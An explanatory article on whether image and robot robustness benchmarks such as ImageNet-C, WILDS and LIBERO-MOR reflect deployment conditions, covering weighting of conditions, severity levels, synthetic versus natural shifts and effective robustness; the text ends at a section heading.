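# Whether Standard Robustness Benchmarks Capture the Conditions That Deployed Models Face

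## What does it mean for a robustness benchmark to match deployment?

A robustness benchmark is a fixed test of how well a machine learning model performs on inputs that differ from its training data. In image recognition, the test might use blurred, noisy or foggy versions of ordinary photographs. Researchers have built other benchmarks from images taken at a hospital that didn't supply the training data, from reworded questions, and from simulated robots with faulty sensors. These tests matter because a model that does well in the laboratory can do badly in deployment. How well a good score predicts performance in deployment depends on whether the differences in the test resemble those in deployment.

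Training data are the examples a model learns from, and test data are the examples its developers then use to measure its performance. The makers of a phone app that names garden plants might collect 100,000 labelled photographs, train a model on 90,000 of them and test it on the other 10,000. If they split the photographs at random, the test score is an in-distribution accuracy, which estimates how the model would do on more photographs of the same kind. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people test or use it on. It would occur here if the makers took their photographs in summer and a user pointed the phone at a bare shrub in January. The Stanford AI Lab gives a more serious example, a diagnostic model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used in others.

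A test can include a synthetic shift or a natural one. The makers of the plant app could create a synthetic shift by running a blur filter over their 10,000 test photographs, or a natural one by photographing plants in January. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines natural shifts as those that use only unmodified images, and synthetic shifts as those that alter existing images specifically to test robustness. Synthetic shifts are precise and easy to apply to any image, and they dominate the best-known benchmarks, including ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. Natural shifts are messier because several things change at once. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts, describes photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in which the light,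 angle, background, vegetation and mix of animals all vary from one camera to the next.

A natural shift is a difference between two real collections of data, neither of which has to resemble the conditions a given model will face, so a natural shift may not be a realistic one. The general definition of robustness doesn't settle which shifts to test either. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that international standards define robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its performance "under any circumstances". No finite test can cover every circumstance, so whoever builds a benchmark has to choose some, and the choice can suit one deployment and not another.

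### Accuracy in use as a weighted sum

A little arithmetic makes the idea of a match exact. Divide the cases a model meets in use into conditions that do not overlap and that together cover everything, such as clear weather, fog and night. Let p(c) be the share of cases that fall in condition c, and a(c) the model's accuracy on those cases. Its accuracy in use is then

$$A = \sum_{c} p(c)\,a(c)$$

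If 80 of every 1,000 cases occur in fog and the model gets 70 percent of those right, fog contributes 56 correct answers per 1,000 cases. Adding the contributions from all conditions gives the total number of correct answers per 1,000.

Reliability engineers use the same sum for failures. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates the chance of a misclassification in each, and weights each cell by the probability that the next input falls in it. The weights come from the operational profile, a software engineering term for a numerical description of how people will use a program. *WILDS* (Koh and colleagues) uses a similar formula, in which the training and test data are mixtures of the same set of domains (hospitals, cameras, regions) in different proportions.

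Every benchmark score is also a weighted sum, with weight q(c) and measured accuracy b(c) for each condition c. The benchmark fully matches a deployment when q(c) equals p(c) and b(c) equals a(c) for every condition. Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy testing assumes the test set represents the operational profile. In practice, developers tend to collect balanced data, with plenty of examples in each category, partly because they do not yet know the profile.

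How much the weights can matter is easiest to see in an invented example. Two models, A and B, recognize objects in street scenes.

| | Clear | Fog | Night | Model A overall | Model B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model A | 90% | 70% | 40% | | |
| Accuracy of model B | 86% | 72% | 60% | | |
| Benchmark with equal weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 66.7% | **72.7%** |
| Site 1, mostly clear | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | **87.4%** | 84.4% |
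| Site 2, mostly night | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 58.0% | **69.0%** |

B scores six points higher than A on the benchmark. At the first site A is better by three points, and at the second B is better by eleven. The models are the same in every row, so which one is better depends on how much weight each condition gets. With fog fixed at 8 percent of cases, B overtakes A once night scenes pass about 15 percent, so a buyer with a rough idea of how often the cameras run at night could choose correctly.

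Something close to this happens with real models. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot-control models on 40 simulated household tasks, first undisturbed and then under 22 kinds of disturbance, from camera blur to delayed commands. AVA-VLA completed 95.00 percent of the undisturbed episodes and 49.67 percent of the disturbed ones, while CogACT completed 94.00 and 58.33 percent. On these figures, CogACT is the better choice if the benchmark's mix of disturbances affects more than about a tenth of the work. However, AVA-VLA's one-point lead on the undisturbed tasks is two episodes in 200 and could easily be luck. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) provides a firmer case, in which OpenPI had the highest average success rate under altered conditions, 85.31 percent, although several models beat it on the unaltered test.

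Changing the weights given to different conditions does not always change a ranking. If one model is at least as accurate as another in every condition, no weighting can rank it lower. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) shifted the weight from an even spread of fault severities toward mild faults, and the top four models kept their places, though the order below them changed slightly. Reweighting the questions in language tests gave more mixed results. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) drew 100,000 random sets of weights. About half of them reversed the top two models on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, but fewer than one in 10,000 did so on CNN/Daily Mail, a news summarization test. Rankings that combine several tests can also be fragile. In *BenchScope* (2026), moderate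 changes to the weights of six language benchmarks replaced the top model 19 percent of the time. One cannot tell in advance whether a ranking will survive a change of weights, but it is easy to check if the benchmark's builders publish results for each condition separately.

### Five kinds of mismatch

The formula allows four kinds of error, and there is a fifth that it does not show.

A benchmark may omit a condition that occurs in use, which gives that condition a weight of zero. For example, a buyer in Norway may use a street-scene model that nobody tested in snow. If the rest of the benchmark is right, omitting a condition that makes up 2 percent of cases cannot change overall accuracy by more than two percentage points. This limit is less reassuring for common conditions and for conditions that nobody thought of. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann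 and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 tests of whether AI systems behave safely and classed 170 of them as covering only known risks with predetermined triggers.

A benchmark's weights may not match how often each condition occurs in deployment. Benchmarks usually weight conditions equally, but the effect of equal weighting depends on how the builder divided up the conditions. Ten of the 22 disturbances in *LIBERO-MOR* affect the robot's vision and two affect the physical scene, so vision accounts for 45 percent of the overall disturbed score and the scene for 9 percent. Chen and colleagues chose equal weights to make comparisons transparent, and they acknowledge that a site with frequent communication delays may need different ones. The distortion can be far larger in safety tests. Yu and colleagues observe that benchmarks that count how often a language model refuses harmful requests treat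 every category of harm as equally common, while the real frequencies differ by orders of magnitude. They propose multiplying the non-refusal rate in each category by that category's share of real requests, which gives one term of the weighted sum.

A benchmark may include the right condition at the wrong severity, such as fog that is thicker or thinner than the site's. This can change a(c) drastically. Chen and colleagues applied motion blur to the camera image at three strengths: 5, 9 and 15 pixels. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, kept 60.5 percent of its undisturbed success rate at the mildest setting, 28.6 percent at the middle one and 2.2 percent at the strongest. Another, TBD-VLA, kept about 68 percent at all three. The two models hold up fairly similarly when cameras blur slightly but very differently when they blur badly, and an average over the three settings describes neither situation.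 Treating each severity as a separate condition turns this error into one of weights, but that only helps if somebody knows how often each severity occurs. The sensor-fault researchers write that neither of their two weightings estimates how often the severities occur in deployment.

Synthetic corruptions may differ from the real conditions they imitate. Software fog may be a uniform pale haze laid over a finished photograph, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, scatters light from headlights and leaves droplets on the lens. Adjusting the strength of the software fog can correct its severity but can't add these missing effects. How much this matters seems to vary with the type of corruption. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites evidence that robustness to synthetic blur predicts robustness to real blur very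 well, but it also cites experiments in which robustness to the usual synthetic corruptions did not correlate with robustness to natural ones.

Lastly, the score may measure something other than the outcome that matters. All four errors above concern the accuracy figure, but a benchmark could get that figure right and still mislead. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a traffic-light classifier, where plain accuracy counts calling a red light green, which is dangerous, the same as calling a green light red, which is a nuisance. In the wildlife example of Koh and colleagues, conservationists may want to know how many individual animals of each species live in an area, and may care most about the rare ones, but the convenient test is average accuracy in naming the species in each photograph. There can also be a mismatch between score and outcome that no reweighting would fix. Yu and colleagues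 note that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm it does.

The formula can account for part of this error. If a(c) is the average benefit or harm from the model's answers in condition c, rather than the share that are correct, the same sum gives the expected benefit or harm in use. Rare conditions can then dominate the sum. Fog on 1 percent of journeys barely changes average accuracy, but it may account for most of the expected injuries.

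### Three uses of a benchmark

Whether a mismatch matters depends on how the score is used. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue that a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that different conclusions need different assumptions. Robustness benchmarks can be used to rank models, predict their accuracy in deployment, or find their weaknesses, and these uses are worth considering separately.

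Ranking is comparatively forgiving. If the benchmark's fog is too thick but costs two models the same number of points, the error cancels and the order survives. ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which much of computer vision developed, illustrates this. Freiesleben and Zezulka find substantial evidence that ImageNet scores put models in the right order for many other image-classification tasks, while the absolute scores drop sharply even under small changes to the data. A researcher choosing between designs can live with that. Someone who needs to know whether a system will make one mistake in twenty or one in five cannot. (Ranking has a complication of its own: models that are more accurate in general tend to be more accurate under shift too, which is why some researchers rank by effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy would predict.)

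Predicting the level is the most demanding use, because the errors in weights and accuracies must be small or happen to offset one another. More test questions do not help if they come from the wrong conditions. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. However, even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and the questions at a particular site may be different.

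When a benchmark is used to find weaknesses, how much weight it gives each condition hardly matters, as long as the relevant condition is included and the failure is real. Chen and colleagues found that adding one irrelevant clause to a robot's instructions cut OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5 percent of its undisturbed success rate and AVA-VLA to 1.6 percent, while the other five models kept roughly 60 to 73 percent. An engineer can act on that result without knowing how often users include irrelevant clauses in their instructions.

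The invented street-scene benchmark works better for some uses than for others. For the second site, it ranks the models correctly but overstates A's accuracy by almost nine points. For the first site, it gets both the order and the levels wrong. For both sites, it reveals A's weakness at night. A test that perfectly matched the first site would predict overall accuracy well but give only a rough estimate of accuracy at night. In 1,000 scenes drawn at random from that site, only about 20 would be night scenes, and an accuracy of 40 percent measured on 20 scenes has a standard error of about 11 points.

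A benchmark builder can supply b(c) for each condition, but p(c) depends on the deployment site and has to be measured there. NIST's *Measure*, part of its handbook on managing AI risk, advises organizations to assess how far measurements from one context carry over to another. It also notes that collecting data that reflect everything a system will do is often difficult and sometimes impossible. The NIST recommendations listed in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* include testing a system before deployment in conditions similar to those expected, and recording where the test setting and the deployment differ.

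## How are image corruption benchmarks built, and what do they leave out?

ImageNet-C is the best-known image corruption benchmark. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built it by applying 15 software corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. This produced 3.75 million altered photographs that needed no new labels. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) note in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that other researchers soon applied the same method to handwritten digits, object detection and image segmentation.

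### From 75 tests to one score

The corruptions fall into four groups.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a frosted window, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing toward an object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
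| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, stretching of small regions, enlargement of a small image, file compression |

Some of the filters are partly random. The fog filter, for example, generates a new cloud for each photograph. Developers may train a model on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on other data, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions because they want to measure how models perform on unfamiliar ones. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning.

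Some corruptions are much harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would mix them unevenly. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E is the share of images a model gets wrong at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error (CE) and the mean corruption error (mCE) are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

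Averaged over the five severities of fog, ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassifies about 54.1 percent of images and AlexNet 81.9 percent, a ratio of 0.66. For brightness, the error rates are 32.2 and 56.5 percent (0.57), and for Gaussian noise, 70.9 and 88.6 percent (0.80). If the benchmark had only these three corruptions, ResNet-50's mCE, the average of these ratios, would be 67.7 percent. Over all 15, it is 76.7 percent. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 percent by construction.

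A model can lower its mCE by classifying images more accurately in general, even if it is no more robust to corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative mCE, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images. Fog adds about 30 points to ResNet-50's error and 38 to AlexNet's, a ratio of 0.79. But over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better architectures had raised accuracy but barely changed robustness.

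### Frequency in the definition and in the score

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over the corruptions a classifier might meet:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Here P is the probability that the classifier f gives the right label y to the corrupted image c(x). Under this definition, the chance of drawing each corruption should approximate its real-world frequency. This is the same weighted sum that describes accuracy in deployment, with p(c) as the weights.

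The mCE averages the 15 corruptions with equal weights. Frost counts as much as changes in brightness, although brightness varies in nearly every outdoor scene and frost is rare in most places and impossible in some. Noise gets a fifth of the weight because three of the corruptions are types of noise. Clean images get no weight, though they may be most of a deployed model's input. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much each corruption counts. A one-point improvement on brightness lowers the mCE about 1.6 times as much as a one-point improvement on impulse noise, because AlexNet made fewer errors on brightness. Schneider and colleagues note that the mCE is only one possible way to average the corruptions.

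The published results give a rough idea of how much the weighting of corruptions matters. ResNet-50 beats VGG-19 with batch normalization, an older design, on clean images and on all 15 corruptions, so no weighting of the corruptions could reverse their order. VGG-19 has a better mCE than the smaller ResNet-18 (81.6 against 84.7 percent), but ResNet-18 is better on frosted glass, elastic distortion and pixelation. ResNet-18 gets about 57 percent of pixelated images wrong and VGG-19 about 61 percent, while VGG-19 leads by 4.4 points on clean images. A service that received only clean photographs and enlarged thumbnails would therefore do better with ResNet-18 if the thumbnails were as pixelated as the benchmark's images and made up more than about half of its traffic.

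### Who sets the severity?

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the five severity levels themselves and do not tie them to measurements of real fog or camera shake. They describe the levels as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing" and say this wide range tests each corruption thoroughly. That is sensible for a general test, but a buyer cannot tell which level resembles a rainy day at a particular site.

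The steps between severity levels are also uneven. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports this for ImageNet-C-style corruptions, using three standard measures of how far an altered image departs from the original. For some corruptions, the measured distortion did not rise steadily with the severity number. The top level, severity 5, may also be too strong to be a fair test. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object. In the mCE, severity 5 accounts for a fifth of the images and presumably more than a fifth of the errors.

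One remedy is to tie each severity level to something measurable in the image. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests whether software can find people in aerial search-and-rescue images, does this for nine corruptions. For example, its three low-light levels correspond to exposure losses of 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops (each stop halves the light). But corruptions with similar measurements were not always equally difficult. At the highest severity, simulated smoke and dust left almost identical contrast in the image, yet one detector found 39.1 percent of the people under one and 5.8 percent under the other. *AegisBench* also states that its levels were not fitted to measurements from real incidents.

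Severity matters less if models rank in the same order at every level. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CNS-Bench*. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make pictures of 100 ImageNet categories, and trained small add-on adapters to control the strength of each shift, such as how much snow appears or how much the picture looks like a painting. They compared more than 40 classifiers on eight shifts in style and six in weather. The ranking of architectures stayed the same at every strength of the cartoon style, but it changed with the strength of the painting style, where a standard vision transformer did better than its rivals when the effect was mild and worse when it was strong.

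Dünkel and colleagues also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which a model misclassifies it. Failures accumulated gradually in snow, but in the cartoon style many occurred at about the same strength, perhaps because the models started to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet category. The researchers recommend reporting accuracy at each strength instead of a single average. That would help a buyer who knows roughly how severe conditions get, though a slider setting of 1.5 does not translate directly into centimetres of snow. The researchers also acknowledge that a generator can alter more than the intended feature, so some failures may have another cause.

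### Flat filters and scenes with depth

ImageNet-C's filters work on a photograph as a flat grid of pixels. In a real scene, distance changes what fog and blur do. Kar, Yeo and colleagues, in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which take the geometry of the scene into account. For fog they use the standard optical model

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

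where R is the clean image at pixel x, A is the colour of the light scattered by the fog, d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and β sets the thickness. The factor t is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. Suppose the fog lets through 90 percent of the light from a car 10 metres away. It then lets through only about 35 percent from a car at 100 metres and 4 percent from one at 300. A flat filter gives all three cars the same treatment, which probably makes the near one too hard to recognize and the far one too easy.

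A flat motion blur filter smears everything equally, but when a real camera moves sideways, nearby objects streak and distant ones barely shift. Kar and colleagues reproduce this depth-dependent blur by turning the photograph into a cloud of points in space, moving a virtual camera through it and blending the views. For photographs without depth data, they use a model that estimates depth from a single image.

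To check realism, they compared their focus effects with ones made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for high-quality visual effects. The errors of a model that estimates the orientation of surfaces had a correlation of 0.80 across the two sets, and the flat blur of the older benchmark matched After Effects less well. This is good evidence that depth matters for blur, although the standard of comparison was itself software. (Real lamps and lenses can also produce such effects.)

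For object recognition, the missing depth does not distort the comparison of models very much. Kar and colleagues applied their three-dimensional corruptions to ImageNet and found broadly the same trends among robust models as on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. In one, the training method ANT clearly outperformed another method, AugMix, on the flat corruptions but roughly tied with it on the three-dimensional ones. Kar and colleagues also used image similarity to match the strength of their corruptions to ImageNet-C's levels, which makes the two benchmarks comparable but also means that the newer one uses the same arbitrary scale of severity.

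### Corruptions that arrive together

A camera in dim light needs a longer exposure, which produces more motion blur. Darkness and blur therefore tend to occur together in the field, but ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time. (Its images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so every noisy image is also slightly compressed, but this combination is accidental.) Its 15 corruptions form 105 pairs, so testing every pair with five severities for each corruption would require 2,625 conditions instead of 75, and most of the combinations would seldom occur.

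In *RobustCLEVR*, Drenkow and Unberath (2023) propose choosing combinations of corruptions based on the causal relationships between them. The benchmark builder draws a diagram showing which corruptions influence which others, and the software samples each corruption's severity on a continuous scale, taking those influences into account. They demonstrated this on computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects, using six models that divide a scene into its separate objects. The score, from 0 to 100, measures the overlap between the objects a model outlines and the true ones.

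Their results for GNM and SPAIR, two of the better models, show how much the arrangement can matter. On clean scenes, SPAIR scores 73 and GNM scores 61.

| Test | GNM | SPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Noise alone, all severities equally likely | 58.0 | **72.1** |
| Noise at the end of a chain of seven linked corruptions, all severities equally likely | **44.7** | 37.0 |
| The same chain, mostly mild severities | 47.1 | 47.1 |

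SPAIR handles noise well but does poorly with gamma, a change in how the image renders light and dark. It loses most of its lead at gamma, the third corruption in the chain, and never recovers it. A benchmark of isolated corruptions would have revealed this weakness, but nobody could have predicted the chain's outcome from the separate scores. The last row matters as much as the reversal above it, because the same seven corruptions produce a tie when severe cases are less common.

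Drenkow and Unberath show that a ranking can depend on links between corruptions. They do not claim that their chain describes real cameras, and their scenes are far simpler than photographs. Determining which links exist at a given site requires measurement or expert knowledge.

### Training on something close to the test

The rule against training on the test corruptions still allows training on similar ones. Developers often use data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that an augmentation can resemble a test corruption without being the same operation. In one small experiment, they trained models on images made by overlaying shifted copies of a photograph. These models were not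 trained on motion blur, yet they did much better on it than a model trained on clean images, because the overlaid copies look like a blur.

They then measured the resemblance. They represented each alteration by the average change it causes in the internal signals of a trained network, and took the distance from a corruption to the nearest of many sampled augmentations:

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

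The distance measure uses the nearest augmentation instead of the average one because a network can learn from a few similar examples. Networks trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur had low error on impulse noise unless the mixture contained almost none of it. Across 512 augmentation schemes, smaller distances went with lower error, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. The tests used a version of the benchmark built on small images.

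If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that a model with standard training had about the same error rate on both sets. The error rates below are percentages.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Change |
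|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds squares of noise to training images, improves on standard training by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new set. It matches AugMix on ImageNet-C and trails it by four points on the new set. Five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop in performance on the new set, so the new corruptions are unlikely to be simply harder.

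The new set is no closer to deployment than the old one, since its corruptions include sparkles, checkerboards and plasma-like noise, which few cameras produce. It does show how much a robustness score can depend on which corruptions the builders happened to pick, although DeepAugment with AugMix keeps more than half of its 17-point gain on the new set. Mintun and colleagues compare a benchmark of 15 corruptions to a test set with 15 examples, and recommend holding back a separate group of dissimilar corruptions for the final evaluation.

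### Models that adjust to their surroundings

Most of the gaps described so far are reasons to distrust a good score, but a bad score can also mislead. ImageNet-C tests a model on each image in isolation, without letting it adapt to corruption seen in earlier images. In deployment, a factory camera may take thousands of images in a row through the same smear of dirt, and a car may spend some time in a sandstorm. Schneider and colleagues argue that a model could use these successive images to adapt, and that ImageNet-C therefore understates robustness in many applications, though not all.

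Their method relies on batch normalization, a component of many image networks that rescales internal signals using means and variances recorded during training. Corruption shifts those signals, so the recorded values no longer fit. Schneider and colleagues recompute them from recent images, which need no labels. With few images to go on, they blend old and new:

$$\bar{\mu}=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

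Here μ_s is the mean recorded in training, μ_t is the mean over the n recent images, and N controls how much weight μ_s gets. If N is 16 and n is 8, μ_t gets a third of the weight. The same rule applies to the variance.

Adapting ResNet-50 to the corrupted images lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 percent to 71.4 with a single image, 65.0 with eight, and 62.2 with all the images of a given corruption and severity. Adaptation also changed the ranking of some models. ANT had a lower mCE than AugMix without adaptation (63.4 percent versus 65.3), but a higher one with full adaptation (53.6 versus 51.0). Two research groups could therefore rank these methods differently on the same images, depending on whether they let the models adapt.

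The benefit of adaptation depends on how consistent the corruption is from one image to the next. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities together, ResNet-50's error fell only from 61.1 to 60.9 percent. A website that accepts photographs from millions of phones is closer to this shuffled case. Adaptation also did not help models trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and it made the largest one slightly worse. Developers now commonly train on collections far larger than ImageNet, so the benefit may be smaller today. The best results also come from batches spread over ImageNet's 1,000 categories. If a camera sees only bottles, the batch statistics would reflect the bottles as well as the dirt on the lens, which might make adaptation less reliable.

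### The case for tests that do not imitate deployment

The clearest advantage of ImageNet-C is that it lets researchers isolate the effect of a corruption, though it was not designed to predict how a model will perform in a particular hospital or on a particular road. Each corrupted image has a clean version, so a researcher who sees accuracy fall knows that the corruption caused it. Natural data rarely allow this. Dünkel and colleagues found that a classifier did worse on real photographs taken in bad weather than on their images with generated weather, and they attribute part of the gap to differences in image quality, size and noise rather than to the weather itself.

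Synthetic tests are also easy to build and repeat. The images need no new labels, and any laboratory can run the same filters on the same photographs. *AegisBench* fixes every random element so that its images are identical on any computer. Photographing real corruption, as Kar and colleagues point out, takes a great deal of manual work. A fixed public test also stops researchers from changing the criteria or picking the corruptions their method handles best, which Hendrycks and Dietterich intended from the start. If every site built its own benchmark, each might be realistic, but results from different sites would not be comparable.

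Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure whether machines can cope with the unexpected, as people do when they first see a new Instagram filter. A copy of last year's conditions at one site would be the wrong test of this, because next year's may differ. A broad and somewhat arbitrary set of corruptions could be a better sample of the unexpected. The results of Mintun and colleagues weaken this argument, since 15 corruptions are a small sample and some gains barely extend beyond it. But the broader augmentation methods kept part of their advantage on corruptions chosen to be unlike the originals, so the results don't refute it.

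A test can also find weaknesses without data on how often each condition occurs in deployment. In a companion test, Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which an image changed very slightly from frame to frame. When the object's size changed, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6 percent of the time.

Frequency drops out altogether when the question concerns the worst case. The commonest example is the adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that someone has calculated to make a particular model fail. Instead of an average over corruptions, the usual measure takes the minimum over all changes δ smaller than some budget b:

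$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<b}P\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

An attacker chooses conditions deliberately. If a system has one exploitable weakness, the attacker will return to it, even if the conditions that expose it almost never arise by chance. Records of past use are therefore a poor guide to how much weight a security test should give each condition.

A security test has to match what a real attacker wants and is able to do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found more than fifty papers using the standard setup, in which the attacker receives an ordinary input at random and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. Attackers usually have easier options. Someone who wants a driverless car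 to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and people who stream pirated sports broadcasts can crop the picture visibly, since their viewers don't mind.

Small changes most resemble a real threat when the attacker cannot choose the starting point and gains something from subtlety, such as more time before anyone notices. Even then, Gilmer and colleagues observe, an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one. They ask researchers who claim a security benefit to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions, but accept that there are other reasons to study such perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich found one such reason in Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against adversarial perturbations that had already failed against determined attackers. On small images, it made a network switch answers about 40 percent less often under ordinary perturbations.

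## Does robustness to synthetic corruptions predict robustness to natural variation?

Synthetic corruptions can help a buyer even if they look nothing like the deployment site, as long as models that do well on them also do well on natural images. Researchers check this by scoring many models on both and computing the correlation, which is near 1 when the two scores rise and fall together and near 0 when they are unrelated. Published correlations range from about zero to above 0.9, and much of the disagreement arises because only some researchers first removed the effect of each model's ordinary accuracy.

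### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

A high score under shift may reflect general skill instead of robustness. Taori and colleagues separate the two by measuring effective robustness. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy one would expect from a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is x. Then

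$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

β is the accuracy expected of a model under shift, given its ordinary accuracy. It is estimated from 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special effort to make them robust, by converting each accuracy x to log odds, ln(x/(1−x)), and fitting a straight line. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and a model above it does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

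Taori and colleagues describe one model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent under shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90 to 76. Suppose the line predicts 68 percent for the first and 80 for the second (these two figures are invented). The first model's effective robustness is then +7 points and the second's is −4. The first is more robust, but the second is more accurate on both test sets, and most buyers should choose it.

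A high ρ is therefore no guarantee of a useful model. Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that has had some robustness treatment with the untreated model f:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

If the first model above was produced by treating a model that scored 86 percent on ordinary images and 77 percent under shift, its relative robustness is −2 points. The treatment narrowed the gap between the two scores mainly by making the model worse on ordinary images. A worthwhile treatment raises both effective robustness (ρ) and relative robustness (τ).

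### Little transfer on ImageNet

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings, including 38 image corruptions and seven natural shifts. Their main natural test was ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among the standard models, accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly. The fit was nearly as good on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied positions and surroundings.

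Some models departed from the standard recipe, including 86 with an explicit robustness treatment. Many had high effective robustness on the synthetic tests. Across these models, the correlation between effective robustness on image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, which means that one score accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

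However, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied little, and the best among the more accurate models was around two points. When nearly every model is close to the line, small measurement errors can hide a real relationship. The low correlation is still evidence against the treatments, since a method that made models much more robust to this shift would have stood out.

An average over many corruptions might also hide a few that predict well. Taori and colleagues found that brightness and Gaussian blur tracked shifts between datasets better than most corruptions did, though no single corruption was a consistent predictor. Models trained with brightness changes or Gaussian blur had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets.

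More varied training data was the main thing that helped. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. But a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.2, so a large dataset was not enough. When Taori and colleagues trained models on subsets of ImageNet as small as a thirty-second of the original, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same.

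Small differences between video frames were a partial exception. Taori and colleagues took a frame from a video and checked whether a model also got the most difficult of the neighbouring frames right. Models trained on adversarial perturbations had average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. This makes sense, because both the training and the test involve changes that people barely notice. Yet the ResNet-50 models trained this way were, on average, less accurate on these frames than the same network without that training, with relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points.

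### Drawings, real blur and French shops

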